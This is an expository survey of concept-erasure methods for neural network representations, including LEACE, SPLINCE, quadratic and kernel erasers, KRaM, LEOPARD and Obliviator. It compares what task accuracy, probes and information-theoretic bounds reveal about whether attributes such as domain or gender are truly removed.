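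Ghosh and colleagues tested the obvious explanation, that the networks recognise the field and use it as a shortcut to the cell type. Among cells of the same type, a linear probe identified the right field 25.1% of the time, compared with 1.2% from knowing the type alone. They then removed up to 256 directions with LEACE and refitted the classifier. The probe's accuracy fell to 5.4%, 82% of the way to the 1.2% floor, but cell classification on the split without shared fields lost only 0.17 points.

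Erasure removed most of the linearly readable field identity and left task performance almost unchanged, which is an excellent result by the usual standard. However, the benchmark gap stayed at 0.93 to 0.95 points, so erasure did not reduce the advantage that field identity was thought to cause.

They had also tried gradient reversal, a form of adversarial training. One architecture, ConvNeXt-T, evaded the adversary by making fields easier to identify, and the separate linear probe's accuracy rose from 29.5% to 55.1%. A later adversary, linear like the probe, lowered the probe's accuracy in all three architectures they tried, but the gap again did not change. From these results combined with the LEACE ones, they estimated that a 20-point drop in the probe's accuracy changes the gap by at most 0.1 points.

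One intervention did shrink the siblings' advantage, from 1.72 points to 0.46. Ghosh and colleagues gave each test cell the colour statistics of an unfamiliar field containing the same cell type. They had to know the cell type to choose the field, so the method can help diagnose the problem but can't fix it. The result suggests that the networks benefit from the familiar appearance of a field, in a nonlinear or spatial form that a linear edit to the final features does not remove. Alternatively, training on the siblings may have already moved the test cells towards the right type, so that removing the field's identity afterwards comes too late. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

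Every field in SIPaKMeD contains one type of cell, so a representation with no linear information about the field would have none about the cell type either. The loss of accuracy could be small only because the erasure was partial.

### Faces, and a test far from the erased attribute

*From Measurement to Mitigation* reports nearly unchanged accuracy on ImageNet after removing facial identity with erasers developed on face photographs, a different kind of picture. The paper's own method averages the representations of each person's photos and deletes the main directions in which these averages differ, 256 for the image encoder DINOv2 and 192 for the other encoders. The paper compares this method with LEACE, tuned to leave as little identity information as possible on validation data. Both erasers were applied to ImageNet without changes, and their results there differed by no more than experimental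 noise.

ImageNet's categories are mostly animals and objects, so the directions that separate one face from another probably matter little for classifying them. Losing information about age, expression or hairstyle would hardly lower accuracy, so high accuracy here is weak evidence that such information survived. The paper also tested a model built for copy detection, the task of recognising an edited version of a particular image, and its performance dropped by a few percent.

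Results given as a percentage of the original accuracy also depend on the original figure being right. *LEACE* corrects an error of this kind. Its submitted version showed BERT predicting missing words better after random directions were deleted, because the unedited model's accuracy was entered as 0.892 instead of 0.928.

### Teaching a classifier to ignore style

*Explaining Domain Shifts in Language* is the closest of these studies to the photo-and-drawing example, and it does not change the representations. It uses CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, to score how well an image matches phrases such as "round shape" or "red color". A linear layer with weights W then predicts the image's category from these concept scores. A classifier trained on photographs may learn to recognise apples by their redness and then fail on a pencil sketch.

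The method, LanCE, works out from language alone how a change of style would alter the scores. It takes CLIP's representation of "a sketch of an apple", subtracts that of "a photo of an apple", and compares the difference with every concept phrase to get a predicted change a. It repeats this for 200 styles that GPT-3.5 listed, and for every category. Training then minimises

classification loss + λ · average of |W a|,

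with λ set to 1. The second term pushes the classifier towards weights for which a change of style has no effect on the answer.

LanCE raised accuracy on new styles and kept it on photographs. With a classifier called LaBO, the results were:

| Training photos | Other style | Accuracy on photos | Accuracy on other style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Paintings | 81.91% → 82.34% | 56.24% → 59.60% |
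| Animals (AwA2) | Clip art | 97.14% → 97.26% | 84.15% → 87.66% |
| Animals (LAD) | Sculptures | 97.41% → 98.12% | 74.56% → 80.00% |
| Vehicles | 3D models | 99.90% → 99.93% | 63.17% → 68.01% |

The improvement does not depend entirely on anticipating the right style, since descriptions unrelated to sculpture still brought accuracy on sculptures to 77.70%. But CLIP did better without any training on photos for both clip art (90.26%) and sculptures (82.05%).

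LanCE changes only W. The image features and concept scores stay the same, so a probe can identify the style just as well as without LanCE. The paper uses "erasing" to mean removing the style's influence on the answer. That is enough for a robust classifier, but it would not stop someone who received the features from identifying the style.

Concepts are also hard to divide neatly into style and content. In the paper, asking a language model for concepts that hold in every style helped only with some training domains. Deer have antlers in both photographs and cartoons, for example, but a cartoonist may simplify or exaggerate the antlers so much that they produce quite different scores.

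Category predictions can also stay fixed while domain information increases. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) tests this on PACS and OfficeHome, another collection of objects in several styles. It appends the domain label to each 512-dimensional representation and makes the category classifier ignore the added numbers, so its predictions cannot change. The domain can then be recovered perfectly from the representation.

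### When only one domain keeps its categories

In the studies discussed so far, the category classifier had labels from all the relevant domains. *Maximal Domain Independent Representations Improve Transfer Learning* (Li, Bertino and colleagues, 2023) shows what can go wrong when a classifier trains on labels from only one. The paper is about domain adaptation, where a classifier learns from a labelled source domain and has to work on an unlabelled target domain. One existing method, the domain separation network, splits each representation into a shared part and a domain-specific part. An adversarial discriminator tries to detect the domain from the shared part, and a decoder must rebuild the image from both parts together.

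A useless solution can meet all of these requirements. Suppose the shared part contains the correct label for every source image and a random label for every target image. The source classifier is perfect. The discriminator receives the same mixture of labels from both domains, so it cannot distinguish them. The domain-specific part supplies everything else the decoder needs. But the shared part contains no information about what a target image shows. Li and colleagues call this the hidden information effect.

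Li and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten categories, with upright source images and upside-down target images. An ordinary domain separation network classified 66.8% of the target images correctly. When the researchers added a penalty during training on the information in the shared part of the representation, target accuracy fell to 18.3%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. After they removed the penalty and trained further, accuracy recovered only to 32.6%. While the penalty was on, the classification loss on source images remained minimal and image reconstruction got no worse.

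To fix this, they penalise information in the domain-specific part, so that the shared part has to carry as much as possible. This method reached 66.9% on the same test, and other disturbances during training hardly affected it.

LEACE is much less likely to fail this way, since it applies one fixed linear map to every input and cannot learn to write random labels into half of them. The evaluation can still have the same flaw. If someone removes the medium from a set of photos and drawings and then checks category accuracy only on the photos, the score won't show whether the drawings lost their category information.

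### Shape labels

None of these studies tests whether shape information remains after erasure. Their task labels are topics, authorship, cell types and object names, and a network can often identify an object from colour, texture or background. The apple classifier that relies on redness would keep its accuracy on photographs even if the representation had lost all information about roundness.

Several datasets would allow a direct test. In dSprites, a program draws simple shapes and records each one's type, size, position and rotation, so an experimenter could erase one property and measure the others. Coloured digits separate a numeral's shape from its colour. Texture-shape conflict images combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline with an elephant's skin. A limited search found no study that fits an eraser to any of these datasets, or to matched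 synthetic and scanned 3D objects, and then measures shape.

The nearest result is probably another experiment by Li and colleagues, since a digit is defined by its shape. They trained on MNIST, which has handwritten digits on plain backgrounds, and tested on MNIST-M, which places the digits on coloured photographic backgrounds. Their method, which makes the features less dependent on the domain, scored 82.0%, compared with 56.6% for a classifier trained only on the plain digits and 98.7% for one trained on MNIST-M itself. But the network learned its features for this task, so the result doesn't show whether shape survives when someone edits the features of a network that has already been trained.

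### What each study measured

The table gives one representative result for each edit. "Not measured" refers to the experiment in that row.

| Study and edit | Task score | Is the attribute gone? | Did other information survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues: source or language, with LEACE | Topic purity 0.380 → 0.549; Recall@1 0.175 → 0.826 | Plot of two dimensions, on the fitting documents | 16 unrelated benchmarks, no drop above 0.009; individual properties not measured |
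| Kuznetsov and colleagues: sentence structure, with LEACE | Detection across domains 73.0% → 75.1% | Domain not measured | Not measured |
| Kuznetsov and colleagues: selected BERT coordinates | Detection across domains 82.4% → 92.1% | Domain not measured | No: all ten linguistic probes got worse |
| Ghosh and colleagues: microscope field, with LEACE | Loss of 0.17 points | Partly: linear probe 25.1% → 5.4%; nonlinear probes not measured | Not measured; the benchmark gap did not change |
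| *From Measurement to Mitigation*: facial identity, with two linear erasers | ImageNet accuracy close to 100% of the original | Identity leakage measured | Copy detection down a few percent; other facial properties not measured |
| *Explaining Domain Shifts in Language*: influence of style on the classifier | Photos 97.41% → 98.12%; sculptures 74.56% → 80.00% | No: the features are unchanged | Yes: the features are unchanged |
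| Li and colleagues: domain, by adversarial training with a penalty on the shared part | Source classification loss stayed minimal | Discriminator during training | No: target accuracy 66.8% → 18.3% |

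## What task accuracy can and cannot detect

A task score measures information about one label. Converting the score into bits shows how little of a representation it covers.

### From accuracy to bits

Suppose a dataset contains ten equally common shapes. Identifying a picture's shape then takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After an erasure, a classifier names the shape correctly for 95% of new pictures. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how uncertain the true shape can still be once we know the classifier's answer. With k possible labels and an error rate of e, the remaining uncertainty is at most

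h(e) + e · log₂(k − 1),

where h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e). The first term is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. The second is the uncertainty about which other shape is the true one when the answer is wrong. For an error rate of 0.05 and ten shapes, the terms are 0.286 and 0.158 bits, about 0.44 in total. The answers therefore carry at least 3.32 − 0.44 = 2.88 bits about shape. The edited representation must carry at least as much, because the classifier computes its answers from it and computation cannot add information about the picture.

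The guaranteed minimum is 3.21 bits of information at 99% accuracy, 2.54 at 90%, 0.74 at 50%, and zero at 10%, the accuracy expected from guessing. The true amount can be much higher. For example, a classifier that calls every square a circle and every circle a square gets both shapes wrong, but its answers still identify them perfectly.

This calculation does not involve the domain. Telling four equally common domains apart takes 2 bits, so if every shape is equally common in every domain, a representation that supports 95% shape accuracy can hold anything from 0 to 2 bits about the domain. Shape accuracy also does not limit how much the representation can hold about pose, size and texture, as long as they vary independently of shape.

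This changes when shape and domain are correlated. If five of the shapes occur only as photos and the other five only as drawings, the shape determines the medium, which carries 1 bit of information. At 95% accuracy, at most 0.44 bits of uncertainty about the shape remain, and the uncertainty about the medium can't be larger than that. The representation must therefore still contain at least 0.55 bits about the medium, which proves that the erasure was incomplete.

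### Four coordinates and four edits

A constructed example shows how different edits can share a perfect task score. Each representation has four coordinates, (s, u, v, w):

- s is the shape, −1 or 1.
- u is the domain, 0 or 1.
- v is −1 or 1 in domain 0, and −3 or 3 in domain 1.
- w is the pose, −1 or 1.

Shape, domain, pose and the sign of v are independent, and each takes its two values equally often. The sign of v has no particular meaning.

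Only the mean of u differs between the two domains, so LEACE replaces u with its overall mean of ½ and leaves the other coordinates unchanged. An ideal edit would keep shape and pose but also set v to zero, because the size of v reveals the domain. A fourth possibility is a collapse that keeps only the shape.

| Edit | Edited vector | Shape accuracy | Domain, logistic probe | Domain, best possible method | Pose accuracy |
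|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (s, u, v, w) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| LEACE | (s, ½, v, w) | 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Ideal | (s, ½, 0, w) | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Collapse | (s, ½, 0, 0) | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Shape accuracy is 100% in all four rows, so it does not distinguish them. Adding a logistic probe (a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy) for the domain would separate the unedited vectors from the other three, but LEACE, the ideal edit and the collapse would still get the same score.

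The logistic probe fails on v because v has a mean of zero in both domains. By the theorem behind LEACE, no linear predictor can then achieve a lower expected convex loss than a constant guess, which here has a loss of 1 bit per picture. But the threshold rule "domain 1 if v is above 2" is 75% accurate, better than chance, because it is right for every picture in domain 0 and half of those in domain 1. Cross-entropy training would not produce this rule, because its loss is 2.05 bits per picture as a logistic predictor with the score v − 2.

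AUROC also fails to detect the domain. A random picture from domain 1 has a higher v than a random picture from domain 0 exactly half the time, so the AUROC of v is 0.5. But the probe separates the domains perfectly if it receives the absolute value of v.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, describe a more extreme gap between loss and accuracy. A classifier that always gives the correct label a probability just above one half has perfect accuracy, but its cross-entropy is almost that of a coin toss. They therefore add an accuracy-based definition of guardedness, which limits how much more accurate any linear classifier can be than the best constant guess. The LEACE output in the table is guarded for convex losses but falls short of the accuracy-based definition by 25 points.

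The difference also affects real probes. A logistic probe trained on v with a finite sample gets weights close to zero, and sampling noise determines its threshold. Depending on that threshold, its accuracy on new pictures can be 25%, 50% or 75%, even though its loss stays close to 1 bit.

### Domain information in the predicted labels

Even if an eraser leaves domain information in the vectors, the task classifier's predicted labels might not reveal it. That could be enough for someone who releases only those labels. Ravfogel and colleagues examined when a linear classifier's labels can reveal an attribute that linear probes can't detect in the vectors.

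The leak is limited when the task has two possible labels. If both values of the attribute are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the attribute with accuracy more than ε above guessing, the gap between the two groups' distributions of predicted labels is at most 4ε. This gap is summed over both labels, so it can't exceed 2. The threshold rule on v reaches the 4ε limit. It gives the label "above 2" to half of domain 1 and none of domain 0, so the gap is 1 and ε is 0.25.

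With three or more labels, a classifier can leak much more. For example, a classifier on the same LEACE output could give three labels the scores v − 2, −v − 2 and 0, which are all linear in v, and pick the label with the highest score. It would pick the first label when v is 3, the second when v is −3, and the third when v is −1 or 1, so the label would reveal the domain exactly. The guarantee for linear predictors does not cover this classifier because picking the highest score is a nonlinear step.

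Ravfogel and colleagues used R-LACE to remove gender from BERT representations of biographies. Linear classifiers could then predict gender at most 2 percentage points better than always guessing the more common one. They also trained classifiers to reveal gender through labels that could mean anything, and four to eight labels were enough to recover it almost completely. In the experiments with two labels, classifiers trained to distinguish professions revealed far less about gender than classifiers trained to reveal it. The result with more labels therefore shows what an adversary could build, and an ordinary task classifier may reveal much less.

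Task accuracy does limit this kind of leak when the domain is independent of the task label. If every predicted label is correct, the labels are the true shapes, which contain no information about the domain. At 95% accuracy on ten shapes, only the mistakes can contain domain information, and Fano's calculation in reverse limits it to 0.44 bits per picture. This limit does not apply to the classifier's scores or the vectors.

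### Frozen and refitted classifiers

A frozen classifier tests whether the edited vectors still work with weights trained on the original ones, while refitting the classifier tests whether the task label can still be predicted from the edited vectors with new weights. In the four-coordinate example, flipping the sign of s removes no information, but it lowers the accuracy of a frozen shape classifier from 100% to 0%. A refitted one stays at 100%.

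*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) found a milder version of this in networks that learn one task after another. In most setups, fewer of the units that had represented concepts from the old task became active after training on a new one. A linear map back to the old coordinates recovered a large fraction of them. The paper concludes that many apparently forgotten concepts had become harder to read in the old format but were not irreversibly lost.

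Refitting can also bring back some of the behaviour that the erasure was meant to prevent. In the *LEACE* experiment on biographies, refitting the profession classifier recovered part of its lost accuracy but also made its treatment of women and men less equal. For each profession, the experiment measured the gap between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier identified correctly, then combined these gaps as a root mean square. The combined gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084 after erasure and rose to 0.158 after refitting. Refitting therefore undid about two thirds of the reduction in unequal treatment, although accuracy alone showed a small improvement. LEACE had equalised the average representations of women and men overall but not within each profession, and the refitted classifier probably used the remaining differences.

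### SPLINCE and the limits of refitting

LEACE and mean projection never use the task label. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduce an eraser that does. SPLINCE imposes two conditions on the edited representation r(X), where Z is the attribute and Y the task label:

- Cov(r(X), Z) = 0, so that no linear predictor can find the attribute.
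- Cov(r(X), Y) = Cov(X, Y), so that the linear relation to the task stays exactly as it was.

SPLINCE moves the data least of all the affine maps that meet both conditions. To construct it for a binary attribute and a binary task, let W be the whitening matrix from LEACE, and let a = WΣ_XZ and b = WΣ_XY be the attribute and task directions after whitening.

1. Take the part of a at right angles to b: a⊥ = a − (a·b / b·b) b.
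2. Rescale it: c = a⊥ / (a·a⊥).
3. Edit each representation: r(x) = x − Σ_XZ · g(x), where g(x) = cᵀW(x − E[X]).

LEACE has the same form, with c = a / (a·a). In both methods, g(x) estimates the input's domain and sets how far the input moves. LEACE bases this estimate on all the linear evidence, while SPLINCE uses only evidence that is uncorrelated with the task label. Subtraction in SPLINCE therefore cannot change the representation's covariance with the label.

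If a and b are at right angles, the two methods are identical. If they are parallel, a⊥ is zero and the construction fails, since no map can both delete and preserve the same direction.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* points out that preserving only the size of the task covariance would be a weaker condition than the one SPLINCE imposes. An edit could preserve the size but make the covariance point along another coordinate, where a frozen classifier might have zero weight.

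Suppose the first coordinate is 1 for a dog and −1 for a house, and the second is 1 for a photo and −1 for a drawing. Dogs and houses are equally common, and 80% of the dogs are photos and 80% of the houses are drawings, so the correlation between the two coordinates is 0.6.

| Picture | Original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of dog | (1, 1) | (0.4, 0) | (0.625, 0.375) |
| Drawing of dog | (1, −1) | (1.6, 0) | (2.5, 1.5) |
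| Photo of house | (−1, 1) | (−1.6, 0) | (−2.5, −1.5) |
| Drawing of house | (−1, −1) | (−0.4, 0) | (−0.625, −0.375) |
| Covariance with dog or house | (1, 0.6) | (0.64, 0) | (1, 0.6) |
| Mean squared move | 0 | 1.36 | 2.125 |

SPLINCE restores the original covariance but moves the pictures further than LEACE does. Both methods reduce the data to a single line, and the SPLINCE vectors are the LEACE vectors stretched and rotated. Object accuracy is 100% after either edit. All four pictures also remain distinct, so a nonlinear probe could still identify the medium every time.

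A theorem by Holstege and colleagues explains why the choice between such methods often makes no difference. If two projections have the same kernel, meaning that they delete the same directions, a linear classifier refitted without regularisation reaches the same loss and makes the same predictions on both.

To prove this, let P₁ and P₂ be the two projections. Applying P₂ to x changes it only by a vector in their shared kernel, which P₁ maps to zero, so P₁P₂x = P₁x. For any weights θ on the first set of edited vectors, the score is θᵀP₁x = (θᵀP₁)P₂x, so the weights θᵀP₁ give the same scores on the second set. The same argument works with P₁ and P₂ swapped, so both edits allow exactly the same sets of scores.

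Mean projection, LEACE and SPLINCE all remove the direction between the two group means, so their task accuracy after an unregularised refit should be the same. Any differences would come from the training procedure, and comparing the accuracies could not show which method did less damage.

Regularisation can make the edits perform differently. It penalises large weights, so it favours edits that leave the useful signal at a larger scale, where smaller weights give the same predictions. In the example, the SPLINCE vectors are 1.82 times as long as the LEACE vectors, so the squared-weight penalty for the same predictions is 3.3 times smaller.

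A frozen classifier can also show a difference between the methods, because it cannot adjust its weights to the edited vectors. This probably explains much of the difference between LLaMA 7B's losses after LEACE and after SAL. Given the same vectors, the two methods delete the same directions, but the frozen layers that follow cannot adapt to how each method changes them.

The frozen score is therefore more useful to an experimenter who edits one layer and leaves the later layers unchanged. It also reflects displacement that refitting would hide. The refitted score is more useful to the hospital that releases representations, because the recipients will train their own classifiers. Reporting both scores takes little extra work, and a large gap between them indicates that the edit changed how the task information is encoded more than how much of it there is.

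Holstege and colleagues report that SPLINCE outperformed earlier methods on the biographies and on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes. But SPLINCE uses the task label to decide what to protect, so high accuracy on that label mainly shows that the protection worked. It is weaker evidence that the erasure preserved other properties.

### Redundancy and ceilings

Even information about the task label can be removed with little loss of accuracy. Suppose the label is a shape, coded as −1 or 1, and each of 100 coordinates contains that value plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. One coordinate identifies the shape 69% of the time, while averaging all 100 gives practically perfect accuracy. If an eraser deletes 75 of them, and with them three quarters of the evidence about shape, accuracy falls by only 0.6 points, to 99.4%. With ten coordinates left, it is 94.3%.

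Large language models seem to have a lot of this redundancy. In the *LEACE* experiments, deleting random subspaces left the loss of the larger LLaMA models unchanged to two decimals, as with LLaMA 7B. In the Pythia family, the loss rose from 0.90 to 0.99 bits per byte in the smallest model (160 million parameters), but only from 0.62 to 0.63 in the largest (12 billion).

Redundancy also complicates refitting. If a classifier identified apples by their redness and an edit removed colour, a refitted classifier could use roundness instead and score just as well. That score would show only that another cue was available, while the loss of colour would still lower the frozen classifier's accuracy.

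Accuracy also has a ceiling, because it depends only on which side of the boundary a representation falls on, not on how far away it is. In the four-coordinate example, an eraser could shrink s from ±1 to ±0.01 and shape accuracy would stay at 100%, but even slight noise added later would then cause errors. When a task is already easy, like telling dogs from houses, a representation can be damaged a lot before any mistakes appear.

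Averages can hide damage when accuracy is below the ceiling too. An accuracy of 95% on ten equally common shapes could mean that the model identifies nine of them perfectly and the tenth only half the time. And if accuracy is 95% before and after an edit, the answers can differ on as many as 10% of the pictures. Counting changed answers therefore reveals more than comparing the two percentages.

A small test set can also hide a small drop in accuracy. With 1,000 test pictures and an accuracy of 95%, the standard error is 0.7 points, so a single score cannot rule out a true drop of about 1.4 points. Comparing the two classifiers' answers picture by picture gives a more precise estimate of the drop, because both are tested on the same easy and hard cases.

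### What a drop in accuracy reveals

A drop in accuracy is more informative than a stable score. If a frozen classifier gets clearly worse on new data, the edit changed something the classifier used. If a refitted classifier gets worse too, the label has become harder to predict linearly from the same amount of training data.

Accuracy may drop after an attribute is removed because the attribute was useful for the task or because the edit damaged something else. Deleting a random subspace of the same rank helps to separate these explanations by showing how much accuracy would drop after any edit of that rank. In LLaMA 7B, removing part of speech raised the loss but deleting a random subspace did not, so the effect depended on which directions were removed.

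However, the control does not rule out all collateral damage. With SAL, the loss of every LLaMA model rose above 2.90 bits per byte, the loss a model would have if it predicted from token frequencies alone. Even with LEACE, the loss of Pythia 6.9B rose to 3.57 bits per byte, above its corresponding baseline of 2.66. Losses this high probably occurred because the edited vectors were unlike anything the later layers had received in training, and not only because the models were missing grammatical categories.

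A drop in task accuracy can also show where a network uses an attribute, which a probe cannot. In BERT, linear probes predict part of speech best at the earlier layers. But when the *LEACE* experiments removed part of speech from one layer at a time, the model's ability to predict missing words hardly changed until layer 8, and it fell most at layer 11. INLP had its largest effect at layer 6, but it deleted 360 dimensions, so the effect is hard to attribute to part of speech.

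### When accuracy is the right measure

Task accuracy is the right measure for someone who only wants a program to name the objects in sketches, and who will not share the representations or draw conclusions from them. This user has no reason to care whether a probe can still identify the medium or whether the edit preserved pose. The test does have to match the use. The pictures should be new and come from the domains where the program will run, and the classifier should be frozen or refitted as it will be in practice. For this user, the collapse to s would be the best of the four edits, because it is as accurate as the others and later changes in the domain or the pose cannot affect it.

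## Removing nonlinear traces, and the cost

LEACE makes the group means equal, but a probe with a curved decision boundary can use other differences between the groups. After LEACE, a small neural network still reached an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90 on the celebrity photographs of He and colleagues, and in the four-coordinate example the size of v still revealed the domain. To block such probes, an eraser has to meet a stronger condition than equal means. The strongest is independence, in which the edited vectors have the same distribution in every domain, so no probe can beat guessing. The methods below aim for independence in different ways, and most of them lose some task accuracy.

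### Matching second moments

The natural next step is to equalise the covariances as well. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extends the theorem behind LEACE to polynomial predictors. If every product of up to N coordinates has the same average in all groups, then no polynomial predictor of degree N achieves a lower expected convex loss than the best constant guess. LEACE is the case N = 1. For N = 2, the groups must also have the same variance for each coordinate and the same covariance between each pair.

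Their eraser, quadratic LEACE or QLEACE, needs the attribute label of every input, including new ones. It chooses the shared mean and covariance that all groups can reach with the smallest mean squared movement, then moves each group there. With a single coordinate, the map for group j is

x ← m̄ + (σ̄ / σⱼ)(x − mⱼ),

where mⱼ and σⱼ are the group's mean and standard deviation, and m̄ and σ̄ are their averages over the groups, weighted by group size. With more coordinates, matrix square roots take the place of the ratio. In the four-coordinate example, v has standard deviation 1 in domain 0 and 3 in domain 1, so σ̄ is 2. QLEACE doubles v in the first domain and multiplies it by ⅔ in the second. Every value becomes −2 or 2, which hides the domain and keeps the sign of v.

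A label-free version, ALF-QLEACE, applies the same map to every input. It runs LEACE, then deletes the direction in which one group's covariance differs most from the average covariance. It recomputes the covariances and repeats the deletion step. In the example, it would delete v, including the sign. In general some quadratic information remains, because equalising the covariances exactly could require deleting most of the space.

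Avitan and colleagues tested a similar step, which deletes two directions of unequal covariance after LEACE, on representations from 13 language models and three concepts (39 combinations). On average, a neural-network probe was 18.6 points more accurate than always guessing the majority class after LEACE alone, and 8.9 points more accurate with the extra step. Unequal covariances therefore seem to account for about half of the information LEACE missed.

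### Erasers that use the true label

QLEACE depends on the label, and so does the small edit described earlier that subtracts the group mean and adds back the overall mean. EleutherAI, the research group that published LEACE, calls this edit Oracle LEACE. For two groups it is

x′ = x + (p − z)δ,

where z is 1 for a photo and 0 for a drawing, p is the share of photos, and δ is the photos' mean minus the drawings' mean. No other edit that removes all linear information moves the data less. But EleutherAI warns that the edit can increase the information available to a nonlinear probe.

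Suppose one coordinate is always a whole number and averages 4.6 in photos and 4.4 in drawings, with equal numbers of each. Before the edit, the coordinate is of little use for predicting the medium. Oracle LEACE lowers the value by 0.1 for every photo and raises it by 0.1 for every drawing. Both groups now average 4.5, so the coordinate doesn't help a linear probe identify the medium. But every photo's value is now just below a whole number and every drawing's is just above one, so a nonlinear probe can identify the medium every time.

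Ordinary LEACE cannot add traces of the attribute, because it computes the edited vector from the original vector alone. EleutherAI therefore recommends it for anyone who will train a deep network on the edited vectors. It considers Oracle LEACE, which can add such traces, most useful inside a frozen network, which cannot learn to use them.

The quadratic case has the same problem. Quirke and Belrose erased category information from images, then trained classifiers on them and measured how hard the categories were to learn. LEACE made learning harder for every architecture. QLEACE usually made it harder still for simple feedforward networks. With two modern architectures, Swin and ConvNeXt, QLEACE slowed learning at first, but after about 16 passes through the data the loss dropped sharply and ended below the loss on unedited images, an effect they call backfiring. Pixel values lie within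 fixed limits, which QLEACE stretches differently for each category, so a flexible network can learn to recognise the stretching.

The label-free version cannot backfire in this way, but on some datasets it made learning easier than LEACE did. Quirke and Belrose conclude that known quadratic erasers are unreliable. Any eraser that needs the true label of a new input is a poor choice for someone who will release representations, even if a linear probe cannot recover the attribute afterwards.

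### Kernel erasers

A kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two vectors as their inner product after mapping them into a larger space of nonlinear features, such as squares and products of the coordinates. Kernel erasers apply a linear method in that space. Kernelized concept erasure (KCE) uses the adversarial game of R-LACE, and kSAL uses SAL. The inputs are the vectors, their labels and a choice of kernel.

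Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this falls short because the guarantee covers only adversaries that are linear in the same feature space. For example, if we map the coordinate v to the pair (v, v²), the average of v² is 1 in domain 0 and 9 in domain 1, so LEACE in this larger space replaces v² with its overall mean of 5. It leaves v unchanged because v has the same mean in both domains. A new probe can then square v and recover the domain.

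Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested KCE on a dataset of tweets that uses dialect as a stand-in for the author's race. After erasure, a neural-network probe still identified the dialect with 80.1% accuracy, down from 87.7%. Guessing gives about 50%. Accuracy on sentiment, the task label, fell from 75.5% to 75.0%.

### KRaM's rate-distortion objective

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues proposed a different approach, KRaM, which trains a neural network to rearrange the vectors. It uses a quantity from data compression, the number of bits needed to store a set of vectors up to a small error ε. For n vectors of dimension d, stacked as the rows of Z,

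R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) ZZᵀ).

The more the vectors spread out, the larger R(Z) becomes. A second version, R(Z|K), multiplies each entry of ZZᵀ by the similarity K of the two inputs' labels. For a categorical attribute, K is 1 for a pair with the same label and 0 otherwise, so R(Z|K) adds up the spread within each group. KRaM maximises

R(Z|K) − λ |R(Z) − b|,

where b is the spread of the original vectors and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term pushes members of the same group apart. The second keeps the whole cloud roughly the same size, so that the groups have to spread into each other's territory. Without it, the groups could expand and stay separate. If training shrank the cloud instead, all the vectors would become nearly identical.

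KRaM can also erase continuous attributes and lists of numbers, with a smoother choice of K. The published theorem bounds the value of the objective, but not what a probe can recover. We should not expect such a bound for a categorical attribute, because both terms of the objective depend only on each group's average products of coordinates. For example, a coordinate equal to 1 for every photo and −1 for every drawing has the same square in both groups. If the other coordinates average zero in each group, the objective does not penalise this coordinate, even though it completely reveals whether an image is a photo or a drawing.

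The reported results were much better than this worst case. On the tweets, dialect accuracy fell to 54.0% and sentiment accuracy to 72.4%. On GloVe word vectors, gender accuracy fell from 100% to 52.6%.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also ran KRaM on coloured digits, in one of the few erasure experiments that measure shape. The background colour had a correlation of 0.8 with the digit in the training pictures and none in the test pictures. Erasing the colour raised digit accuracy from 79.9% to 87.1%, so enough information about shape survived to tell the ten digits apart. They did not report how well a probe could still read the colour, so the gain shows only that the classifier relied less on colour.

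### Density matching with a projection

LEOPARD, the method introduced in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compares the whole distributions of the groups. It uses maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For photos p and drawings q,

MMD² = average k(p, p′) + average k(q, q′) − 2 · average k(p, q),

where k is a kernel that gives nearby vectors a high similarity. If photos are on average more similar to other photos than to drawings, and drawings to other drawings, MMD² is positive. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

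The user supplies the vectors, a categorical attribute and the number r of dimensions to keep. LEOPARD searches for the r-dimensional projection that minimizes MMD². In the four-coordinate example with r = 2, it could keep shape and pose and delete both u and v. The projection does not use a new input's label, so it cannot backfire.

An MMD of exactly zero would guarantee independence, but training only makes an estimate of it small, and a projection that keeps many dimensions may be unable to reach zero. The cascaded version first runs an orthogonal form of LEACE, which adds the linear guarantee. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports these results for gender and profession in the biographies, using 768-dimensional BERT representations. FaRM is a predecessor of KRaM.

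| Eraser | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
| LEOPARD without LEACE, 10 dimensions kept | 58.8% | 53.4% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% |
| Guessing | 53.5% | 33.5% |

Reducing the dimensions from 150 to 50 lowered gender accuracy by 1.8 points and profession accuracy by 11.4. With 350 dimensions, profession accuracy was 72.7%. The paper suggests setting a limit on leakage and keeping as many dimensions as that limit allows.

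The paper also argues that an orthogonal projection preserves the distances between vectors, but it preserves only the part of a distance that lies within the kept dimensions. On GloVe, the correlation between vector similarity and human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64 with the cascaded version at 125 dimensions, and to 0.45 with the plain version at 75.

### Obliviator's iterative removal

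Obliviator measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC. HSIC compares two tables, one listing the similarity of every pair of edited vectors and the other listing the similarity of their attribute labels. It is high when pairs that are similar in one table tend to be similar in the other. With a suitable similarity function, or kernel, such as the Gaussian, the true HSIC is zero only when the edited vectors and the attribute are independent. In that case, even the probe that squares v cannot recover the attribute from the edited vectors.

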